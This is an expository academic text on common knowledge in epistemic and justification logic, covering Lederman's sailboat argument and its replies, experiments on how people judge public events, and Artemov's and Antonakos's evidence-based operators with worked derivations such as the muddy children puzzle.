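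The argument also applies to properties other than height. If width and curvature can vary too, then far enough along the chain the boat might look like a giant piece of canvas hanging from a pole. Small changes in pitch and volume can likewise turn a spoken announcement into animal noises. In the most extreme version, Roman might look slightly greyer and lumpier to Columba than he does, and after enough such steps he might be a rock. Since a rock knows nothing, at that level the players lack mutual knowledge that Roman knows anything, and hence they have no common knowledge of anything. Lederman thinks the hypothesis that nobody ever has common knowledge is worth taking seriously, but does not claim to have proved it about real people, because the argument requires the facts about perceptual error to be public, and they rarely are.

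A blunter argument is that nobody is completely certain of anything, so nobody can be certain that others are certain, and common knowledge is impossible. If knowledge requires complete certainty, this argument rules out individual knowledge too, so the problem isn't specific to groups. If it doesn't, the conclusion doesn't follow without an explanation of how small doubts add up. The sailboat argument provides one, and it is compatible with both players knowing that the mast is taller than 100 cm, and even with 36 levels of mutual knowledge.

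### Which premises can we deny?

Someone who wants to keep the link between publicity and common knowledge has to reject one of the premises. Denying that the mast's height is public looks hopeless, since this is as clear a case of public information as any. Accepting the premises but denying that they are common knowledge is also hard, because the hosts announced them publicly, so they are common knowledge by the principle that public information is common knowledge.

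Lederman has another version of the argument for anyone who distrusts talk of how tall something "looks". In this version, the players write down estimates of the height. Neither can rule out that the other has written a number one centimetre lower, and the argument proceeds one centimetre at a time.

Closure fails for p-belief, because someone can be 95% sure of each of two statements without being 95% sure of both. This suggests settling for common p-belief, as Paternotte's account would allow. The classroom example worked because there was an event F that everyone was confident of whenever it occurred. Such an event is harder to find on the game show. Take "the mast looks taller than 200 cm to both players". If it looks 201 cm tall to Roman, the event may well be occurring, but he can't be 95% sure that it looks taller than 200 cm to Columba. Lederman turns this into a probabilistic version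 of the argument, whose premises include common certainty of the facts about perceptual error. A defender of common p-belief could reject that premise, but Lederman replies that the theorems that make common p-belief seem useful also assume common certainty, about things like the players' payoffs and rationality. Anyone who accepts common certainty about those things has little reason to reject it about perceptual error. Someone could still give an argument that relies on common p-belief alone, though Lederman knew of no convincing one.

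The remaining option is to reject interpersonal ignorance. According to Sbardolini, Daniel Immerman does so because people sometimes know that things look a certain way and could not look some other way. To stop the argument, there must be some height between 100 and 300 cm at which a player can rule out that the mast looks even slightly shorter to the other player, and it is difficult to see what would make one height special. Immerman's reply is more attractive for seeing a goat than for judging a mast's height, since people do not normally perceive something as almost a goat. But Lederman's canvas argument targets this kind of perception, so a defender of the reply would have to hold that we may ignore such distortions in ordinary circumstances.

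### Common knowledge for ideal people only

Sbardolini accepts the argument for ordinary people but denies that it works for ideally rational ones. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to an ideally rational person, that person knows it does not look 291 cm tall to another. Ideally rational people are therefore never ignorant of each other's minds in the way the argument requires.

Part of Sbardolini's reason is that a different argument raises the same problem. Suppose two ideally rational people start with the same probabilities, update them by Bayes' rule, and now publicly disagree about φ. If everything public is common knowledge, then they have common knowledge that they disagree, which Aumann's theorem rules out. Immerman's reply doesn't address this case because the case doesn't involve perception. Sbardolini deals with both arguments by concluding that ideally rational people neither misjudge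 each other's minds nor disagree.

They are then very unlike us, and Sbardolini argues that we should not think of them as a convenient simplification, like a frictionless plane in physics. A real object behaves more like the idealized one as friction decreases, but adding levels of mutual knowledge need not make people behave more as they would with common knowledge. In Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game, two players gain from choosing the same action, but which action is best depends on whether p is true, and p probably is. Only one of them finds out. If p is false, that player's computer automatically e-mails the other's, which confirms receipt, and the confirmations continue until a message gets lost. If the players had common knowledge that p is false, they would choose the action that is best in that case. But after any finite number of e-mails, a rational player still chooses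 the action that is best if p is true.

Rubinstein's result depends on the messages being automatic and free. Sbardolini notes that players who choose whether to send messages, or have to pay to send them, can sometimes coordinate after finitely many messages. But one discontinuity is enough to show that we can't always treat common knowledge as the limit of many levels of mutual knowledge.

This defence keeps economic and linguistic models that assume common knowledge, but gives up the claim that they predict what ordinary people do. It also uses "rational" more broadly than usual. Roman and Columba already reason perfectly, but Roman can't work out how the mast looks to Columba by reasoning alone. Sbardolini's ideal people also need information about each other, and the account leaves it unclear how they get it.

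### Publicity without common knowledge

Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, return to Lewis. They accept that the players lack iterated knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm, and propose that for this to be public is for the players to have common *reason to believe* it. The basis A is the scene on the stage, where both players have a full view of the boat and each other. A player can have reason to believe φ without being able to rule out ¬φ, so a chain of possibilities the players can't rule out need not undermine any of their reasons.

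In their model, each player's worlds are ordered by how plausible the player has reason to think them. A player knows φ if φ is true at every world the player considers possible, but has reason to believe φ if it is true at the most plausible ones. With a margin of error of 10 cm, Roman and Columba each consider heights of 290, 300 and 310 cm possible at the actual world, with 300 the most plausible. At the 290 cm world that Roman considers possible, Columba considers 280 cm possible, and a chain of 20 such steps leads from 300 cm down to 100 cm, so iterated knowledge fails. But the most plausible world for both players at the actual world is the actual world, so each has reason to believe that the height is 300 cm, reason to believe that the other has reason to believe this, and so on.

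The result depends heavily on each player having a reason to believe that the mast is one exact height. Suppose Roman's eyesight supports only the claim that the mast is between 290 and 310 cm tall. He then has no reason to exclude 290 cm, and if the mast were that height, Columba would have reason to believe only that it is between 280 and 300 cm. The zigzag argument then applies to reasons to believe as well. Lederman says that his premises remain at least as plausible with "justifiedly believes" in place of "knows". Bozdag and Roy could appeal to Lewis's proof, which yields the whole chain whenever its conditions and axioms hold. But they say that they assume the scene on the stage satisfies these, which is part of what is in dispute.

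Lederman doubts that a single state of mind underlies all the cases we call public. He argues that it is sensible for Roman to press his button as long as he knows that Columba will press hers. Roman can know this from experience, because people usually do their part once they have learned that an action benefits everyone if some obvious condition holds, and have looked at the object and at each other. Four levels of mutual knowledge would also be enough to state a reliable rule of this kind, although Lederman suspects that people respond more directly to what they see. In an earlier thesis, also called *Uncommon Knowledge*, he mocks the view that coordination requires common knowledge by imagining generals who have to explain to their king that they failed to attack because only seventeen messages had got through.

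In *Common knowledge and its limits*, Nagel (2024) proposes that a group has common knowledge when signals such as eye contact unite its members in a single state of mind whose contents must be true. This definition drops the levels of "everyone knows that everyone knows".

### How people judge public events

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether people infer many levels of knowledge when they learn that an event was public. Their first study recruited 69 people online and excluded 9 who failed comprehension checks. Each of the remaining 60 read three stories about two characters, Edward and Sally. In one story, a car crashes in front of the garden where Edward is working. In the public version, Sally is standing there with him. In the "asymmetrical" version, Sally's roommate sees the crash from a window and tells Sally about it, adding that Edward saw it. Edward does not know that Sally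 knows. In the "reciprocal" version, the roommate then also tells Edward about that conversation.

Participants rated from 1 to 100 how certain they were that Edward was having various thoughts. In the public stories, the average rating was 87.7 for the thought that the event had happened, 76.2 for a thought with two levels of knowledge ("Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash"), 74.1 for four levels and 72.5 for six. Ratings for the deeper thoughts were much lower when the event was not public.

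Nobody can follow a sentence with 18 levels, so for that depth the researchers asked participants which of three commentators they agreed with. One thought that Edward and Sally had the knowledge no matter how many more levels were added, another thought that they did not, and the third had no idea.

The second study replaced the stories with animations of two security guards and a coffee spill in a library, in case the stories' wording had caused the difficulty. It recruited 59 people and excluded 2. In its private version, both guards see the spill but neither can see the other.

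| Study | Participants after exclusions | Accepted unlimited levels for a public event | Accepted them for a non-public event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: stories | 60 | 63.3% | 23.3% (asymmetrical) |
| 2: animations | 57 | 89.5% | 17.5% (private) |

People evidently treat public events differently, even at depths where they can't be working through the levels one by one. This fits the proposal that people combine a limited ability to track who knows what with a separate sense that something is "out there". Both studies found a large difference, though they used small samples and few situations.

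These are judgments about whether fictional characters have common knowledge, and they don't settle whether anybody really has it. The researchers counted unlimited levels as the correct answer for a public event, but Lederman disputes the inference from a public event to unlimited levels. The 18-level sentence alone would not decide between these positions, since with a 3% margin the sailboat argument needs 37 steps to get below 100 cm. But most participants agreed with the commentator who set no limit on the number of levels, and that commentator was wrong if Lederman is right. Lewis's account fits the results better, because the researchers meant the question to capture whether Edward had reason to believe the sentence, regardless of whether he could ever think it.

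People also overestimate what is common knowledge, so their judgments cannot serve as evidence that it exists. In the private version of the library scene, neither guard knew that the other had seen anything, so the correct answer was that they had no thoughts about each other's knowledge. The average ratings for such thoughts were still between 30 and 36. Two of the three researchers made a similar mistake while designing the study. They assumed that the asymmetrical stories justified two levels of belief, until the third noticed that they did not.

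## Why does evidence that every agent accepts become common knowledge?

A lecturer writes a proof of φ on the blackboard. By the end of the lecture the students have common knowledge of φ, in an example from *Access-based Intuitionistic Knowledge* (2020). Lewis would begin with what the scene gives each student reason to believe, and his conditions would deliver only reasons. Artemov's explanation is shorter and delivers knowledge. It treats the proof as a justification term t that belongs to nobody in particular, and relies on the inheritance axiom, by which every agent knows whatever t justifies:

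t:φ → K_i φ, for every agent i.

### Two layers and a bridge

According to Artemov and Nogina, in *From Logic of Proofs to Evidence-Based Logics of Knowledge*, logicians have discussed how to combine K_i φ and t:φ in one logic since the early 1990s. Artemov developed three such systems in a 2004 technical report and in *Justified common knowledge* (2006). Each has a layer for the n agents and a layer for the evidence they share. Every K_i obeys the logic T in T_nLP, S4 in S4_nLP and S5 in S5_nLP. In all three systems, the evidence layer is the Logic of Proofs (LP), with application, sum, factivity, the checker and constants that justify the axioms. The inheritance axiom connects the two layers.

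The two kinds of formula can be nested in either order. K_j(t:φ) means that agent j knows that t justifies φ, and t:(K_i φ) means that t justifies the claim that agent i knows φ. The derivation of common knowledge depends on this nesting.

### From one term to every level of knowledge

For any agents i and j:

1. t:φ → !t:(t:φ) is the checker principle.
2. !t:(t:φ) → K_j(t:φ) is the inheritance axiom, with !t as the term and t:φ as the formula.
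3. t:φ → K_j(t:φ) follows from lines 1 and 2.
4. t:φ → K_i φ is the inheritance axiom again.
5. K_j(t:φ → K_i φ) follows from line 4 by necessitation.
6. K_j(t:φ) → K_j K_i φ follows from line 5 and axiom K.
7. t:φ → K_j K_i φ follows from lines 3 and 6.

Since i and j can be any agents, line 7 gives t:φ → E²φ. To reach E³φ, we apply necessitation and axiom K to line 7, which gives K_h(t:φ) → K_h K_j K_i φ for any agent h, and then use line 3 again. Repeating these steps proves t:φ → E^k φ for every k.

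If the language also contains C, there is no need to climb the levels one at a time. Lines 3 and 4 together say that t:φ → E(t:φ ∧ φ). This is the premise of the induction rule, which gives

t:φ → C φ.

The rule also gives t:φ → C(t:φ) from line 3. The students therefore have common knowledge of the theorem and of the fact that the proof on the blackboard proves it.

The worlds where t:φ is true form an event that everyone knows whenever it occurs, and φ is true in all of them. Applying Aumann's definition of common knowledge requires finding such an event, and here every term with a conclusion provides one.

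The derivation never uses axiom 4 or 5 for the agents, so it works even in T_nLP, where an agent may know something without knowing that they know it. The checker supplies this missing introspection for statements that have a shared justification. If i and j are the same agent, line 7 becomes t:φ → K_i K_i φ.

### What happens when an ingredient is missing

A model with three worlds shows why both the checker and necessitation matter. The statement p is true at worlds w1 and w2 and false at w3. Agent b cannot tell w1 from w2, and agent a cannot tell w2 from w3. At w1 both agents know p, but b does not know that a knows p, because b cannot rule out w2, where a does not know p.

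Suppose t justifies p only at w1. Then t:p → K_i p is true at all three worlds for both agents, because both know p at w1 and t:p is false elsewhere. But only the first level, E p, holds at w1. Without the checker, the agents need not know that t justifies p, and b does not know it at w1, because b considers w2 possible and t does not justify p there. With the checker, !t would justify t:p at w1, so b would know that t justifies p, and t:p would have to be true at w2 as well.

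Now let t justify p at w2 as well as w1. At w1, both agents know p and both know that t justifies it. They still lack E²p, because at w2 t:p is true but a does not know p. Inheritance therefore holds at w1 but fails at a world that b considers possible, so b does not know that a has inherited anything, and line 5 is false. The neighbours who watched the vandalism through cracks in their drapes, unaware of each other, were in this position. Even when every agent has the evidence, then, the inheritance formula must also be an axiom, so that it is true throughout the model and we can apply necessitation to it.

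The axiom also fails when the evidence is private. In the earlier example, Ann knows whether p is true, and Bob knows whether p → q is. Suppose every term justifies, at each world, exactly what Ann knows there. These terms satisfy all the principles of the Logic of Proofs because Ann's knowledge obeys axioms K, T and 4, and inheritance holds for Ann. But at world 11, t:p is true and K_B p is false, because Bob considers worlds possible where p is false. Once Ann publicly announces p, only worlds 11 and 10 remain. Whatever she knows is then true at both worlds, so Bob knows it too, and the axiom holds for both agents.

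Logics for private evidence keep track of which agent the evidence belongs to. In *Distributed Knowledge Justification Logics* (2014), for example, the basic formula means that agent i accepts t as a justification for φ. If Ann accepts t, it doesn't follow that Bob does.

### What the axiom takes for granted

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, justification logic lays down axioms for the relation "t justifies φ" without analysing what that relation is, much as propositional logic does for "or". The inheritance axiom likewise restricts the terms to evidence that has already reached everybody, without explaining how it did. This restriction is severe in three respects.

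The evidence has to be public, in the strong sense that everyone knows that everyone has it. Lewis stated this as a separate condition on the situation, but in Artemov's systems it follows from applying necessitation to the axiom. Visual evidence may not be public in this sense. If Lederman's sailboat argument is right, Roman and Columba lack common knowledge of the claim φ that the mast is taller than 100 cm. Nothing they see can then serve as a term t for φ, since t:φ would imply C φ.

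Everyone also has to accept the evidence. Artemov discusses Bertrand Russell's 1912 example of a man who correctly believes that the late Prime Minister's surname began with B. The Prime Minister was Campbell-Bannerman, but the man believes this because he thinks it was Balfour. He ignores a good justification for his belief, r, and relies on a bad one, w. He therefore does not know the statement even though r justifies it, which contradicts the inheritance axiom. Artemov's later models separate the justifications an agent accepts from those that can produce knowledge. In these terms, the inheritance axiom is right only for evidence that every agent accepts and that can produce knowledge for every agent.

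Finally, the evidence has to be infallible. Factivity is a principle of the Logic of Proofs, but it also follows from the fact that t:φ implies K_i φ, which implies φ by axiom T. *Justification Based Reasoning in Dynamic Conflict Resolution* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019) describes an automated car whose radar indicates that the car behind is fast while its lidar, a laser sensor, indicates that it is slow. If both readings were terms, the agents would know two incompatible things, and both would have to be true, which is impossible. So at most one reading can be a term, and the car may be unable to tell which.

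We can relax this last requirement if we only need common belief, which may be false, rather than common knowledge. Lines 1 to 7 do not use factivity or axiom T, so they remain correct if we drop both and read K_i as "agent i believes". Publicity and acceptance are still necessary.

The axiom fits mathematical proof best, because a correct proof can't mislead and anyone can check it. Even so, a student who copies down a proof of φ without understanding it counts as knowing φ only if K_i φ means "φ follows from i's information", which is how Fagin and colleagues read it.

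### Replacing the terms by one operator

Sometimes it matters only that shared evidence exists, not what it is. We can then replace every evidence term with a single operator, J, so that both s:φ and t:φ become J φ. In *Forms of Generic Common Knowledge* (Antonakos, 2013), J φ means that φ is common knowledge arising from a proof or from other evidence that the agents agree to accept. Artemov called this justified common knowledge, and later generic common knowledge.

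The principles for terms turn into axioms K, T and 4 for J, just as they did when we put K_i for every term. J is therefore an S4 operator, whichever logic the agents have. The inheritance axiom becomes the connection principle:

J φ → K_i φ, for every agent i.

Together with necessitation for J and the usual axioms for the agents, this defines three purely modal systems, T_n^J, S4_n^J and S5_n^J. In a model, J has its own accessibility relation, which must be reflexive and transitive and must include every link in any agent's relation.

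The earlier derivation is simpler in this notation. Axiom 4 gives J φ → J J φ, and the connection principle gives J J φ → K_j J φ, so whenever J φ is true, everybody knows J φ. The levels of mutual knowledge then follow as before.

### Recovering the terms

Deleting the terms seems to destroy information, but we can always find terms that work. By Artemov's realization theorem, there is an algorithm that takes any derivation of a formula in S4_n^J and replaces each J in the formula with a term, so that the result is a theorem of S4_nLP. The algorithm leaves the operators K_i unchanged. For example, J φ → J K_i φ is a theorem of S4_n^J, but it doesn't specify the evidence for K_i φ. We can't replace both J's with the same term, because a proof of φ is not in general a proof that agent i knows φ. Artemov proved corresponding theorems for the systems based on T and S5.

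The derivation of J φ → J K_i φ shows where the terms come from. Let the variable x stand for the evidence for φ, and let the constant c_i justify the inheritance axiom for agent i.

| Step | With J | With terms |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom 4, or the checker | J φ → J J φ | x:φ → !x:(x:φ) |
| Necessitation, or a constant | J(J φ → K_i φ) | c_i:(x:φ → K_i φ) |
| Axiom K, or application | J J φ → J K_i φ | !x:(x:φ) → [c_i·!x]:K_i φ |
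| Conclusion | J φ → J K_i φ | x:φ → [c_i·!x]:K_i φ |

In the lecture, x is the proof on the blackboard and !x is a verification of it. If we combine !x with the principle that student i knows whatever the shared evidence justifies, we get c_i·!x, which is evidence that student i knows φ. We can repeat this step with the new term to get [c_j·!(c_i·!x)]:K_j K_i φ, and so on. Each level of mutual knowledge therefore has its own evidence, built from the original proof by adding one constant and one checker per level.

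The operation of sum, which disappears when we replace terms by J, becomes essential when we put them back. Consider J φ ∨ J ψ → J(φ ∨ ψ). If x justifies φ, a constant a for the axiom φ → (φ ∨ ψ) gives a·x as a justification for φ ∨ ψ. If y justifies ψ, a similar constant b gives b·y. Only one term can replace the last J, and it has to work in both cases. The answer is the sum:

(x:φ ∨ y:ψ) → [a·x + b·y]:(φ ∨ ψ).

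In long derivations, the hard part is choosing terms that fit together everywhere. The algorithm needs a derivation without the "cut" rule, which allows a proof to establish a lemma, use it and then drop it from the conclusion. A J that occurred only in such a lemma would have no counterpart in the final formula. Without cuts, the algorithm can trace each J through the derivation. It assigns variables to the J's that act as assumptions and builds terms for the other J's from these variables. Antonakos (2016) explains in *Pairing Traditional and Generic Common Knowledge* that J allows us to eliminate cuts, which makes the realization theorem possible.

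The theorem justifies reading J as "there is shared evidence that", because any evidence used in reasoning with J could in principle be written down. The theorem does not guarantee that the evidence in the assumptions exists. The variable x stands for the evidence for φ that the conclusion depends on, and somebody still has to supply that evidence.

### What any fool knows

The computer scientist John McCarthy had arrived at an operator with the same behaviour decades earlier, without any notion of evidence. He wanted computer programs to represent who knows what. For example, a program that arranges trips must represent that travel agents know who knows which hotels have rooms. *On the Model Theory of Knowledge* (1977) adds to the people in the problem a fictitious person called "any fool", such that everyone knows that everyone else knows whatever any fool knows. The fool is most useful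 when something happens in front of everybody, because one formula about the fool then replaces an endless list of formulas about what people know about each other's knowledge.

In the table, O φ means that any fool knows φ, and S φ means that a given person knows φ. Any fool also counts as a person, so O can replace S.

| Formula | In words | Counterpart for J and K_i |
|---|---|---|
| S φ → φ | What a person knows is true. | T for K_i |
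| O(S φ → φ) | Any fool knows that. | T, with J in front |
| O(O φ → O S φ) | Any fool knows that whatever any fool knows, any fool knows that everyone knows. | J φ → J K_i φ, with J in front |
| O((S φ ∧ S(φ → ψ)) → S ψ) | Any fool knows that everyone can use modus ponens. | K, with J in front |
| O(S φ → S S φ), optional | Any fool knows that people know what they know. | 4, with J in front |
| O(¬S φ → S ¬S φ), optional | Any fool knows that people know what they do not know. | 5, with J in front |

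The connection principle, O φ → S φ, follows from these formulas. O φ implies O S φ by the first and third formulas, and O S φ implies S φ by the first formula with S φ in place of φ.

McCarthy tested the system on a puzzle about three wise men. A king paints a white spot on each man's forehead and tells them that at least one spot is white. Each can see the others' spots but not his own. The king asks them in turn whether they know the colour of their spots. The first two say no, and the third says that his is white.

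Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ mean that the first, second and third man's spot is white. Everything the king and the men say is public, so we can assume that any fool knows each of these facts: at least one spot is white, each man knows the colours of the other two spots, the first man does not know p₁, and the second does not know p₂. Then:

1. If p₂ and p₃ were both false, the first man would see this and would know p₁. He doesn't, so at least one of p₂ and p₃ is true. This uses only things that any fool knows, so any fool knows p₂ ∨ p₃.
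2. By the third formula in the table, any fool also knows that the second man knows p₂ ∨ p₃.
3. If p₃ were false, the second man would see this and would know p₂. He doesn't, so p₃ is true, and any fool knows it.
4. By the connection principle, the third man knows p₃.

With only the K_i, line 1 would have required separate assumptions about what the third man knows about what the second man knows about the first. The operator O covers all these assumptions at once.

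McCarthy's systems have no necessitation rule because, as the draft paper *Formalisms for Reasoning about Knowledge* (1981) explains, we often want to add premises that are true but not known. In the puzzle, p₁ is true, but the first man does not know it. If we added p₁ as an axiom and could apply necessitation to it, he would know the colour of his spot before anyone had spoken. We put O in front of the formulas that everyone knows, which distinguishes them from those that are only true.

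Antonakos proves that, despite this difference, McCarthy's systems and Artemov's are the same. If we write O for J and S_i for K_i, then:

- The first four formulas in the table have the same consequences as T_n^J.
- Adding the fifth gives S4_n^J.
- Adding the sixth as well gives the version of S5_n^J in which J also satisfies axiom 5.

To prove the theorem, we derive each system's principles in the other. Every formula in the table follows from the principle in its last column. In the other direction, we mainly need to show that McCarthy's systems do not need a necessitation rule for their own theorems. Every axiom about knowledge has a version that begins with O, and any fool can use modus ponens, so if φ is a theorem, O φ is one too. This argument also requires that any fool know the truths of propositional logic, which the 1981 draft lists as a separate axiom.

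The change in the last system is necessary because "any fool" is a person, and so has whatever introspection the other people have. The corresponding operation on terms, written ?t, produces a justification for the claim that t does not justify φ whenever that claim is true. The Logic of Proofs has no such operation.

The logician Masahiko Sato had already given possible-worlds models for McCarthy's systems in 1976, proved the systems complete, and shown how to eliminate cuts. Antonakos's theorem adds a link to evidence. Because the systems coincide, the realization theorem applies to O, and we can replace "any fool knows" with explicit terms. Antonakos contrasts the fool, who is the lowest common denominator of what people know, with J, which is more like a reliable authority whose proofs everyone trusts. The same formulas describe both, since both rest on the assumption that everyone knows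 whatever the fool or the authority knows.

### Evidence as messages

A related result in economics does not assume inheritance. Peralta and Tohmé (2020), in *Provability*, consider people who would invest in a project only if it were common knowledge among them that they had evidence of a healthy economy. The set of messages each agent can send may vary from world to world. A message proves an event if the agent has that message in exactly the worlds that make up the event, so nobody can prove anything false. For example, a document proves that the economy is healthy if someone would have it whenever the economy was healthy and never otherwise.

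Peralta and Tohmé add one assumption, that an agent has the same messages at any two worlds the agent cannot tell apart. Given how knowledge divides the worlds into cells, they call an event provable by an agent if some assignment of messages that respects this assumption lets the agent prove it. They show that an event is provable by an agent exactly when the agent knows it at every world where it occurs:

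- Suppose the agent has a message that proves the event. At any world in the event, the agent has the message, and so also has it at every other world in the same cell. All of these worlds are in the event, so the agent knows the event.
- Suppose the agent knows the event wherever it occurs. The event is then made up of whole cells, so we can give the agent a message at exactly those worlds, and the message proves the event.

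It follows that φ is common knowledge at a world if and only if some event that occurs there implies φ and is provable by every agent. This is Aumann's definition with "provable" in place of "known whenever it occurs". Ann can prove p when it is true and ¬p when it is false, and Bob can do the same for p → q. The only event that both can prove is the one containing all four worlds, so neither p nor p → q is common knowledge.

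An agent can usually know more than they can prove. At 11, where p and q are both true, Ann knows p ∨ q because she knows p. But no message of hers can prove exactly p ∨ q. She would need to have that message at 01, where only q is true, but not at 00, where both are false, and she can't tell those two worlds apart. She can instead prove p and let others infer p ∨ q. Peralta and Tohmé show that an agent can prove everything they know only if they can distinguish all the worlds or none of them.

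The assumption about messages serves the same purpose as the checker and inheritance together in line 3. An agent who has a message has it at every world they consider possible, so they know that they have it. Artemov's agents share the evidence itself, whereas Ann's and Bob's messages may be entirely separate, as long as both prove the same event.

Peralta and Tohmé begin with the cells, which already determine what everyone knows, and use them to decide which messages an agent may have. Their theorem therefore does not establish their conclusion that knowledge emerges from evidence and that theories of knowledge should take evidence as basic. One could equally well read the result as showing that evidence depends on knowledge. Artemov's systems do start with evidence, but they require an axiom that makes all of it public.

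## Is justified common knowledge the same as common knowledge?

In a logic that Antonakos uses to compare the two operators, justified common knowledge (J φ) implies common knowledge (C φ), but not the reverse. A proof on a blackboard gives the students both, but a group can have common knowledge of something without shared evidence for it. In this logic, each K_i, J and C satisfies axioms K, T and 4 and the necessitation rule, and both J φ and C φ imply K_i φ for every agent i. Only C has the induction axiom, C(φ → E φ) → (φ → C φ).

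### Two solutions of one equation

C φ is the largest solution of the fixed-point equation X ↔ E(φ ∧ X). J φ is a solution too:

1. J φ → E J φ follows, as before, from axiom 4 for J and the connection principle.
2. J φ → E φ follows from the connection principle.
3. J φ → E(φ ∧ J φ) follows from lines 1 and 2.
4. E(φ ∧ J φ) → J φ holds because anything an agent knows is true, including J φ.

Since C φ is the largest solution, J φ must imply it. We can also derive this from the induction axiom:

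1. C(J φ → E J φ) follows by necessitation, since J φ → E J φ is a theorem.
2. J φ → C J φ follows from line 1 and the induction axiom, with J φ in place of φ.
3. C J φ → C φ holds because J φ → φ is axiom T for J.
4. J φ → C φ follows from lines 2 and 3.

Antonakos refutes the converse with a model that has two agents and two worlds, u and v. The statement p is true at u and false at v. Both agents can tell the worlds apart, so each agent's relation links each world only to itself. J's relation contains these links and one more, from u to v. At u, p is common knowledge because the agents' links never lead to v. But J p is false at u because J's relation links u to v, where p is false.

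For instance, p might mean that a lamp is on, and Ann and Bob might each have their own view of it. If the model is built on the assumption that both can see the lamp, they have common knowledge of p whenever p is true. But their evidence is private, and they may have no shared justification for p.

In this model, the agents know everything that is true, so the fixed-point equation for p reduces to X ↔ (p ∧ X). Its two solutions are the event {u}, which is C p, and the impossible proposition, which is J p.

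### How far J's relation can extend

The agents' relations completely determine C's relation, whereas J's can be any reflexive and transitive relation that includes C's. If J's relation adds no links to C's, J is the same as C. If it links every world to every other, J φ is true only when φ is true at all worlds in the model, which Antonakos calls universal knowledge.

Suppose there are three worlds, 1, 2 and 3, which all the agents can tell apart, and p is true at 1 and 2 only. C p is then true at 1 and 2. If J's relation is an equivalence relation, there are five possibilities:

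| Cells of J's relation | Worlds where J p is true |
|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} (J is the same as C) | 1 and 2 |
| {1, 2}, {3} | 1 and 2 |
| {1}, {2, 3} | 1 |
| {1, 3}, {2} | 2 |
| {1, 2, 3} (universal knowledge) | none |

Every event in the right-hand column solves the fixed-point equation for p. The same model can therefore have several J operators, perhaps for different bodies of shared evidence, but only one C.

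In the dissertation *Forms of Generic Common Knowledge*, Antonakos remarks that universal knowledge can be seen as the least fixed point of the equation. This is true of p in the table, but not in general. When knowledge is factive, the impossible proposition solves the equation for every φ, so it is always the smallest solution. But universal knowledge of p ∨ ¬p is true at every world, so it is not the smallest solution.

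The remark is correct if we compare universal knowledge only with other J operators. The relation for universal knowledge contains all the others, so if φ is universal knowledge, J φ is true whichever relation we choose for J. An operator that made J φ false for every φ would be stronger still, but it would violate necessitation, which requires J φ to be true whenever φ is a theorem.

The two standard logics differ only in the induction axiom. Antonakos shows that if we write C for J in S4_n^J and add the induction axiom, we get exactly the logic of common knowledge for agents who satisfy S4. For S5 agents, J must also satisfy axiom 5. If a logic combines J and C, any formula without C that it proves is already a theorem of S4_n^J, and any formula without J that it proves is already a theorem of the logic with C.

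### When common knowledge is only a premise

In many puzzles, we assume that some facts are common knowledge and ask what one of the agents can work out. For this purpose J is as good as C, by a theorem that Antonakos first published in 2007 under the name "limited conservativity". Let χ, φ and ψ be formulas that contain neither J nor C. Then

χ ∧ C φ → ψ is a theorem of the logic with C if and only if χ ∧ J φ → ψ is a theorem of the logic with J.

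We can think of φ as the rules of the puzzle, χ as facts that need not be common knowledge, and ψ as the answer. The proof has two parts:

- C satisfies every principle that J does. If we have a proof of the formula with J, we can replace J by C throughout and get a proof of the formula with C.
- Suppose that the formula with J is not a theorem. By completeness, there is a model with a world w where χ and J φ are true and ψ is false. J's relation includes every chain of the agents' links, so φ is true at every world reachable from w, and therefore C φ is true at w. This makes w a counterexample to the formula with C too.

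The theorem holds whether the agents satisfy T, S4 or S5. Antonakos proves it for every formula in which J occurs only negatively, meaning that each J is inside an odd number of negations when we rewrite the formula without arrows. The J in χ ∧ J φ → ψ is negative because it is in the "if" part.

We cannot extend the theorem to formulas with J in the conclusion. The induction axiom has one C in its "if" part and one in its conclusion, and if we replace both with J, the result is not a theorem. The two-world model is a counterexample. At both worlds, p → E p is true, so J(p → E p) is true at u. But at u, p is true and J p is false.

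### The muddy children

Suppose a parent tells the two muddy children from earlier, a and b, that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether they know if they are muddy themselves. Both say no. Child a can now work out the answer, and Antonakos derives it using J instead of C. Let A mean that a is muddy and B that b is muddy. We need three premises:

| Premise | Why it is true |
|---|---|
| J(A ∨ B) | The parent said so to both of them. |
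| J(K_b A ∨ K_b ¬A) | Both know that b can see a's forehead. |
| J ¬K_b B | b has said so aloud. |

The following version of the derivation keeps J in front until the last line:

1. J(¬A → B) follows from J(A ∨ B).
2. J K_b(¬A → B) follows from line 1, because J φ → J K_i φ is a theorem.
3. J(K_b ¬A → K_b B) follows from line 2 and axiom K for b.
4. J ¬K_b ¬A follows from line 3 and J ¬K_b B.
5. J K_b A follows from line 4 and J(K_b A ∨ K_b ¬A).
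6. J A follows from line 5, because b can know only what is true.
7. K_a A follows from line 6 and the connection principle.

Line 2 shows why the parent's statement matters, since a did not know that b knew A ∨ B until the parent spoke. The derivation does not use axioms 4 or 5 for the children, so they need no insight into their own knowledge.

We can't add a's own answer, J ¬K_a A, to the premises, because it would contradict line 7. The operators do not represent time. In this derivation, K_b describes what b knew when answering, and K_a describes what a knows after hearing b. To show that b can also work out the answer, we swap the children's names and repeat the derivation.

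Limited conservativity guarantees that we can derive K_a A with J if we can derive it with C. This guarantee does not cover J A, which itself contains J, but we can derive J A here because all the premises begin with J.

Textbooks usually solve the puzzle by deleting worlds from a set of four, one for each combination of clean and muddy foreheads. The parent's statement removes the world where both are clean. If only b were muddy, b would now know it, so b's "no" removes that world as well. Agent a is muddy in both remaining worlds.

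Artemov argues in *On model reasoning in epistemic scenarios* that this solution has a gap. It assumes that the children have common knowledge of the four-world model, but the puzzle gives them common knowledge only of its description. The formal derivation avoids the gap by working from the description. Alternatively, we can prove that the description implies every formula true throughout the model, and argue that this theorem is itself common knowledge. Artemov proves the theorem for any number of children, though the children would have to be clever enough to know it too. This repair also works for some other puzzles about knowledge, but not in general for puzzles about belief.

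### What we gain and lose by using J

Completeness is easier to prove for J than for C, because the usual single model built from maximal consistent sets works for J. It fails for C because C's relation in that model contains links that no finite chain of the agents' links can reproduce. J's relation is allowed to contain such links, so Antonakos only has to check that it includes every agent's links. If agent i considers Δ possible at Γ, and J φ belongs to Γ, then K_i J φ follows from J φ and also belongs to Γ. Hence J φ belongs to Δ, and so does φ.

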